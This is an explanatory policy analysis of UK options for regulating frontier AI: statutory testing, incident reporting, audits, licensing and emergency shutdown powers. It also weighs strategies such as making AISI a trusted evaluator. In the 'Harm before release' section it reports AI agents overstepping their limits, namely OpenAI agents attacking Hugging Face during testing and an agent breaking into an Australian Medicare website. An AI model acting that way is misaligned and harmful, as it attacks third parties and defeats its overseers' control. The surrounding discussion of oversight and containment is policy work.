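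The committee identified ten gaps in the law, including no power to demand access to a model, no duty to report near misses, and inadequate protection for employees who raise concerns. It wants ministers to decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or ban a release, or suspend a service.

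Keeping AISI separate from the regulator should help AISI keep the companies' trust, but the regulator would then need its own technical experts, who are scarce. The committee also says that negotiating an international agreement must not delay protection at home. That position is hard to reconcile with the government's plan.

The business committee's proposal is the better starting point for frontier AI. A law on every use of AI would take longer to write, and arguments about recruitment software could delay rules on models that help people attack hospitals. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, made a similar point about the bill Labour first planned. In a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, it argued that "not everything has to go into this first bill" (*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*).

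A bill can also be too narrow. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had described the scope of their planned bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do nothing about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

### What campaigners and companies want

ControlAI has attracted considerable parliamentary support. More than 125 parliamentarians, including Sobel, belong to a coalition that regards superintelligence as a security threat and supports binding rules on the most powerful AI. Fewer seem to want an outright ban. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* put the number at more than 70 in September.

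Some of the largest companies also want regulation. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. TechRadar noted that a rich company can afford expensive tests more easily than its smaller rivals. OpenAI would address this by applying the rules only to the largest developers. That would protect most start-ups, though it might discourage one from growing past the threshold.

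Microsoft and Meta told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that they would welcome more consistent standards worldwide. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer said the company does not build different models for different countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Under a British rule about training, Meta would therefore have to either change a model for everyone or keep it out of Britain.

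### What a developer would have to do

| Design | Main requirement for a developer | Among its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing for AISI | Nothing, unless Parliament adds a duty to cooperate | Starmer's government, in its reply to the science committee |
| Compulsory testing | Give testers access and complete a safety assessment before release | Business committee |
| Incident reporting | Tell a public body about serious incidents and near misses | Business committee |
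| Independent audit | Let outsiders check its safety claims | Business committee, OpenAI |
| Licensing | Get permission before building or supplying some systems | Joint Committee on Human Rights, ControlAI |
| Emergency powers | Stop training or switch off a system when ordered | Business committee, Sobel |

Testing and auditing overlap, but an audit covers more. A tester might spend a week trying to make a model help with an attack. An auditor would also ask whether the company had protected the model's weights, followed its own safety plan and listened to staff who objected.

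Licensing is the most demanding design because the company cannot go ahead until the state agrees. Its effect depends on where Parliament sets the threshold. An earlier plan from ControlAI would require a licence for any data centre capable of more than 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second. About a hundred of the 5,400 chips in Isambard-AI can together reach that speed. The rule would therefore cover many university and commercial computers that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

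The designs also complement each other, because a regulator could hardly use an emergency power well without test results or incident reports. ControlAI's draft lets the Home Secretary halt an activity for up to six months even if the company has broken no rule, and renew the order after explaining why to Parliament. The Home Secretary would have to disclose the evidence for the order to the company, so someone would need to have collected that evidence beforehand.

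### Why legislate?

The argument for a law has three premises: companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily, existing law mostly governs how people use AI, and some harm happens before a model is released. If all three are true, the state needs powers over developers themselves.

Companies have withheld access. In 2024 the science committee was already worried by reports that AISI could not test some models before release. A legal duty to provide access would deal with a developer that found testing inconvenient. It would be much less useful when the US government is the obstacle, as it reportedly was in September 2026.

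#### Existing law and the copyright argument

Narayan has challenged the second premise. He said at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can train on its own material or buy licences, and a developer that copies without permission usually risks a civil claim rather than prosecution.

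Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law. A model trained entirely on licensed text could still help someone build a weapon. British copyright law also doesn't easily cover training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim in its lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

A better objection is that regulators may need money more than powers. Several told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a lack of resources was the greatest obstacle to effective oversight, according to Computer Weekly. That may well be true of discrimination or data protection, where regulators already have laws to enforce, but more money would not give any of them the power to delay the release of a model that is good at hacking.

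#### Harm before release

The third premise has become much stronger since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. In June an OpenAI agent also broke into a website for Australia's Medicare scheme, but the Australian government did not disclose the breach until late September, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. A duty to report such incidents might have shortened that delay, depending on when OpenAI found out.

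A test before release would have come too late to prevent these cases. They support the business committee's recommendation for rules on how companies isolate their agents during training and testing. However, most training and testing takes place in the United States, where British inspectors have no authority. Incident reporting is more practical for Britain because the government can use a warning about an accident in California to protect hospitals in Leeds.

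#### What a law might cost

Companies might respond to a new law by investing elsewhere or keeping their best models out of Britain. They already delay or withhold some releases here, and rules that add months to a release would probably make this worse. But the EU already has binding rules for some models, so a British duty to report incidents or share test results would add less work if companies could submit the same documents.

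The business committee replies that safeguards encourage businesses to use AI. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure doesn't measure what a safety law would add. Microsoft's representative agreed that people "will not embrace and use a technology that they do not trust". That is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much trust a law would create.

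Friction with Washington is probably the more serious risk. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release in the United States, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". He might treat a British licensing requirement for American models as a trade barrier, and his government has already suspended one technology agreement with Britain in a trade dispute.

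Britain should not base its plans on a new American law, although American policy could change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some of them want much stricter rules than Britain has considered, and one bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But the party does not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

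Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. Parliament could put lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents, in an Act and let ministers update the technical thresholds by regulation. This would weaken parliamentary scrutiny, because MPs cannot amend such regulations and rarely reject them. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by requiring ministers to review the evidence for their safety precautions every six months and report to Parliament. Waiting has not produced better rules either. Models have changed greatly since Labour's promise in 2024, and Britain still has no duties on developers that ministers could update.

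These objections apply most strongly to licensing and least to incident reporting. A sensible first Act would require large developers to report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and give AISI the right to test models offered in Britain. It could let ministers waive the test when a foreign government blocks it, so British users would not automatically lose the model. Ministers could add audits once there were enough qualified auditors.

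### A company with few British assets

Suppose the Californian company planning to release a dangerous model has British customers but no office, staff or data centre in the UK. A fine would be hard to collect, because American courts generally do not enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and failing to send AISI a model is not a crime in California.

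Britain controls access to its own market. An Act could ban British businesses from buying the model. It could also let a court order internet providers and payment companies to cut the service off, as the Online Safety Act already does for other harms. Each design would use that control differently.

A law that put AISI on a statutory footing would give the UK nothing to enforce unless it also imposed duties on companies. Compulsory testing could work as a condition of selling in the UK, provided companies would rather take the test than lose their British customers.

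A duty to report incidents would be easy to evade, since the government may not know that an incident has happened. Protecting whistleblowers would help, though a British Act could do little for an employee in California whose contract and employer are American. Information from other governments might be more useful.

Audits are easier to enforce because the duty can fall on the buyer. Parliament could require hospitals, banks and power companies to use only models that an approved auditor had checked, and the auditor could be American. A developer that refused an audit would lose those customers without anyone having to take it to court.

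Licensing works well for data centres in Britain but not for those in Texas. ControlAI's draft has the same limit, because it does not criminalise activities carried out wholly outside the UK. Under the harshest proposal before MPs, Google DeepMind's researchers in London could therefore face prison, while the Californian company could still train its model in the US.

An emergency order could shut down any British servers running the model and block access to it from Britain. This might stop an attack that depended on those servers. But the order would also take the model away from British security teams using it to find weaknesses in hospital computers, while an attacker abroad could carry on using it.

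## Is there a distinctive British route to leadership in AI?

Britain can plausibly lead in understanding the risks of frontier AI, but it is unlikely to lead in building the systems or in writing rules that other countries copy. Its most promising strategy is to make AISI an evaluator that other governments depend on, and to work with those governments so that AI companies have a reason to care about AISI's results. Even this depends on access to models, which American companies and the US government can withhold.

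### Four meanings of leadership

British governments have promised leadership in AI for almost a decade, but have kept changing what they meant by it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the early changes. In 2017 Theresa May's government wanted Britain to lead in the safe and ethical use of data and AI. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government aimed to make it "a global AI superpower", and in 2023 Rishi Sunak hoped to make it the home of global AI safety regulation. Since then Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, has called for Britain to be an "AI maker", and Andy Burnham has offered it as an "honest broker".

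These slogans mix up four kinds of leadership: building frontier systems, adopting AI widely, setting rules that others follow, and knowing most about the risks. Chatham House's *Where does the UK sit in the global race for AI leadership?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the laboratories' race to the frontier from the race between countries to spread AI through their economies.

Britain is far behind in building frontier systems. *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026) says that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. British AI start-ups raised almost $8 billion in 2025, according to *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (Narayan, 2026). That was a good year for them, but the total was less than a tenth of what Alphabet alone spent on buildings and equipment.

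Leading in adoption is more realistic and may be worth more. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of the economic gains to go to the people and businesses that use AI, because competition limits what developers can charge. The state directs about 45 per cent of spending in the British economy, so ministers can do a lot to promote adoption through public services. But widespread use does not give Britain influence over developers, and a health service that runs on an American model has more to lose if access is cut off. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology (Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026).

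Leadership in setting rules depends mostly on the size of the market, which favours the EU. Britain's best claim to leadership is its knowledge of the risks, because AISI has more money and experience than any similar government body. But knowledge alone does not change what companies do, so this kind of leadership needs some connection to power.

### The European and American alternatives

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission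 can demand access to a model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission therefore has the legal right of access that AISI lacks. It has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use them against American companies.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. But California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies. The state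 laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules.

Keir Starmer wrote in 2025 that Britain did not need to follow either the American or the European path. A frontier developer in San Francisco has more legal duties to California than to the United Kingdom, so Britain does not stand between America and Europe in how it regulates these companies, although people often take Starmer's statement to mean that it does.

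### A middle course

Ritchie and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, want Britain to occupy that middle ground properly. They propose a specialist regulator for the few companies that train the largest models. The regulator would set aims in its rules and let the companies choose how to meet them. A developer would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect its models from theft, and give regulators, customers and users the information they need.

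Under this approach, the government would ask companies to do what many have already promised, so it could set a high standard without driving them away. Rules for the maker and the user can also work together in AI, as they normally do in other industries. For example, a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly.

Few companies would change a product for Britain alone. The EU has about 450 million people, so companies often find it cheaper to meet its standards everywhere than to make two versions. Scholars call this spread of European rules the Brussels Effect. Apple, for example, switched its new iPhones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. Ritchie and colleagues accept that a "London Effect" is less likely and that a developer facing unfamiliar British rules might leave.

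They therefore recommend staying close to the EU's requirements for the most powerful models. That is sensible, and it would reduce the danger of becoming a "regulatory outlier", which the British International Studies Association's *AI Policy Lab Executive Summary* (2026) also warns about. But it leaves little that is distinctively British. A developer that already followed the EU's rules would barely have to change anything to meet the British ones, so this middle course could protect people in Britain without making the country a leader.

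### The trusted evaluator

Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries and to AI companies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says AISI gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has praised the institute for starting large-scale tests as soon as it gets access to a model, which he thought very unusual for a government body.

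Demand for evaluators is growing. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The signatories also plan to publish a collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that people can compare models (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). All of these measures would need people who can test frontier models, and AISI employs many of them.

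Evaluation can also cover whether AI is useful. Britain's universities, regulators and health service could show which systems work in practice, according to ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025). A hospital in another country might value a careful NHS trial more than a developer's own figures.

A more ambitious version would make Britain the home of AI verification, which means checking that a company or country has kept a promise. If several governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, inspectors would need to learn how a data centre had used its chips without seeing the company's secrets. Rival governments would also have to trust the method. Nobody has a complete system for this, so British researchers could lead without first catching up with anyone.

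Lloyd's Register is an encouraging British precedent. It began in eighteenth-century London by grading the condition of ships. It could not stop a bad ship from sailing, but insurers used its grades, so shipowners around the world had a reason to let its surveyors aboard. AISI has staff who can inspect AI models, but no important group of customers insists on its approval.

AISI also has competition. METR and other private evaluators work inside American companies, and the European Commission can compel access and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. If the Commission builds a strong technical team, AISI's informal relationships may no longer look like an advantage.

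### An AI maker

Kendall said in April 2026 that Britain should be "an AI maker not just an AI taker". She aimed to reduce Britain's dependence in the areas that matter most, without proposing self-sufficiency, and to make it an "indispensable partner" in a few parts of the industry, especially chips. Narayan had gone further in February, telling founders that Britain needed to own more technology before it could demand more influence over it.

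Others worry that the government is moving too slowly. UKAI, which represents more than 270 British AI businesses, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" and called for merging the separate funds and plans into one strategy (ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). The Council for Science and Technology asked ministers to consider a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted by The Week, thinks Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by focusing on open models and building many more data centres.

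British technology is attractive because a foreign government finds it harder to take away. In the summer of 2026 the United States temporarily restricted access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The scale is daunting, however. Kendall calculated that 5 per cent of the world market for AI chips in the early 2030s would bring in $50 billion a year. Arm, Britain's most successful chip designer, had revenue of about $4 billion in the year to March 2025, after more than three decades in business. Ownership can also move abroad. The Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, two years after Google bought DeepMind. If the government backs a British company until it is valuable, a foreign buyer may well want it, and ministers would have to decide whether to use their power to block the sale.

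In July, Chatham House advised Britain against trying to match the computing capacity of the United States or China, because the country has limited money, expensive energy and a public that dislikes data centres. It suggested that Britain instead aim for enough domestic capacity to run AI for critical services, with some to spare for start-ups, universities and allied countries. That seems achievable. It would make Britain safer in a dispute, but would not change how OpenAI trains its next model.

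### The honest broker

Burnham bases his offer to broker a global agreement on Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and on AISI's expertise. Before his first meeting with Trump in September, he said he would reassure the president that Britain planned a measured approach to AI, Stanciuc reported. Britain has a precedent in Bletchley Park, where American and Chinese ministers signed the same statement.

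Robert Booth of The Guardian compares the role Burnham wants with that of Harold Macmillan, who acted as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But Britain had its own nuclear weapons to put under the treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev less than a year earlier. Burnham has no British-owned frontier developer to offer, and Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX".

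Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is pessimistic about any agreement of this kind. It argues that Washington and Beijing put national advantage before cooperation, which makes coordination "close to impossible", and that governments should prepare for the possibility that a crisis will change this. A broker could still help in that case by having a workable text ready. China might also doubt that Britain could be an honest broker, since British intelligence works more closely with the United States than with almost anyone else.

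### Pooling with other middle-sized countries

Chatham House says Britain's instinct in technology policy for two decades was to stay close to Washington, and it now thinks relying on that alone is unwise. It recommends working with the many other countries that depend on the same American suppliers. William Hague, a former foreign secretary, similarly wants middle-sized powers to cooperate through new networks while building their own strength.

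Some of those countries have already started. On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Around 20 countries and the EU supported it, including Australia, Canada and Singapore. They want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Leaders from 31 countries later met online, and experts were then to look at possible international mechanisms, according to a Romanian news report (Cotidianul, *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*).

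Chatham House described Britain as "noticeably absent" from the September statement, and BetaKit did not list it among the governments backing the Paris call. Britain has preferred a narrower agreement with Norway, signed on 12 November, to explore working together on computing, defence, AI testing and international rules (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

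The boldest proposal is for these countries to build frontier models together. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that they could probably train one within a few years by combining their computing power, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. However, that figure includes people who left for California long ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

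Middle-sized countries also find it hard to act as a group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives the example of Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. The EU joined in June 2026 after France at first opposed it, and Japan and South Korea were already members. Brookings concludes that countries will keep joining Washington's arrangements until they create one of their own. Each country also has a national company to protect. Canada, for instance, recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

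Sharing tests or buying together is much easier than building a model together. Chatham House suggests that if NATO members agreed on common technical standards for cloud computing, they could combine their orders and switch suppliers more easily. A British minister could pursue such standards without asking any country to give up a national champion.

### Three questions for each strategy

The table lists the asset each of the five strategies relies on, who could take that asset away, and which parts of government have to act together.

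| Strategy | Main asset | Who could take it away | Who must act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle course | Access to the British market | Developers, by leaving; the US government, through trade pressure | Cabinet Office, BIST, DCMS |
| Trusted evaluator | AISI's staff and early access to models | Developers and the US government; companies that hire the staff | Cabinet Office, FCDO, GCHQ, Treasury |
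| AI maker | British researchers and young companies | Foreign buyers and employers | BIST, Cabinet Office, Treasury, MoD, Home Office, energy and housing departments |
| Honest broker | Good relations with rival powers, and the G20 presidency | The American or Chinese president, by refusing to take part | OPMC, FCDO, BIST |
| Pooling | Expertise that partners want | Partners, by choosing Washington or their own companies | FCDO, BIST, Cabinet Office, MoD |

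The US government can damage all of these strategies, but some more than others. If it refused to cooperate at all, Britain could no longer act as a broker. A British law would remain in force, though companies might withdraw the models it was meant to cover. AISI would lose early access to closed American models but keep its staff, its methods and its ability to test open ones. Pooling might become easier, because other countries would have more reason to reduce their dependence on the US. Evaluation and pooling therefore look like the safest investments for a government that cannot predict what Washington will do.

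The last column also favours evaluation. AISI can improve its tests without asking another department, although it needs money from the Treasury and needs the FCDO to persuade other governments to use the results. Becoming an AI maker involves at least seven departments. A chip company may need investment from BIST, an order from the MoD, a visa for its chief engineer and a grid connection. *Why National AI Capability Is a Coordination Challenge* (2026), by the consultancy StateUp, made this point about Kendall's plans when DSIT still existed. The Council for Science and Technology has since asked for a single person to lead the work on sovereignty.

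Even small agreements are complicated. BIST coordinates the British side of the agreement with Norway, but much of the work belongs to Taskforce RAID, AISI and the NCSC, which all answer to other ministers.

### What the sceptics get right

Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that Britain has limited leverage. It lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's market or China's economic weight. A clever strategy can make better use of what Britain has, but Britain would still be a medium-sized customer.

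Reliance on American companies also goes well beyond frontier models. Public services use American cloud providers, which say they operate independently of the US government. A specialist told PoliticsHome it was "not clear" that they could do so in a real dispute. More British testing would not solve this, and rapid adoption of AI could make it worse. Expensive electricity is a serious problem for the maker strategy, as the stalled data centre near Newcastle shows, but matters much less to AISI.

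Frequent changes of policy may be the most avoidable weakness. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake", according to the business magazine Raconteur. In January Kendall said that Britain had two years to secure a place in AI, and by industry estimates the reorganisation could take up six months of that time. Staff are AISI's main asset, so Hogarth's warning applies especially to the strategy that otherwise looks best. Foreign governments will also hesitate to rely on British evaluations if each new Prime Minister redefines the institute that produces them.

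### What fits together and what conflicts

Evaluation and pooling are the best routes to combine, because each supplies what the other lacks. AISI has expertise but no group of customers that insists on its approval. The countries behind the September statement want mandatory testing, but few have a body that can test a frontier model. If they agreed that their hospitals, banks and power companies would buy only models that had passed a common test, developers would have a commercial reason to take part. AISI could design the test with the other institutes in its international network, and each country could enforce the result under its own law. The hardest condition to meet is probably that the EU would have to accept a method partly written outside its borders.

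A narrow British law giving AISI a right to test models would also support the evaluator. A modest amount of British computing capacity would help too, since AISI and its partners need somewhere secure to test open models.

Making AI models and evaluating them are harder to combine. The government's Sovereign AI fund already owns part of Ineffable Intelligence. If that company's models reached the frontier, AISI would be evaluating a business part-owned by the government. Raconteur reported that BIST and the Cabinet Office share responsibility for the fund, and AISI is also in the Cabinet Office. Other countries would have good reason to doubt a favourable result unless AISI were clearly independent of the ministers who made the investment.

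Brokering conflicts most sharply with pooling, because a broker has to seem neutral and joining a coalition means taking a side. This may be why Britain stayed out of the September statement, which Norway and Finland published the day before Burnham met Trump. Staying out could help him in the G20, but it leaves other countries to decide how mandatory testing should work. Passing a British law first would create a similar problem, because Washington might treat it as a hostile opening bid.

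The G20 presidency lasts only a year, so ministers can reasonably prioritise brokering until the Manchester summit in November 2027. Meanwhile, AISI could still help the Norwegian and Finnish coalition with its technical work without Britain signing a political statement, and the November agreement with Norway already provides for cooperation between the two countries' testing bodies. If the summit fails, Britain could take its proposed standards to the coalition instead, but it would have much less influence there if the coalition's experts had already settled on somebody else's tests.
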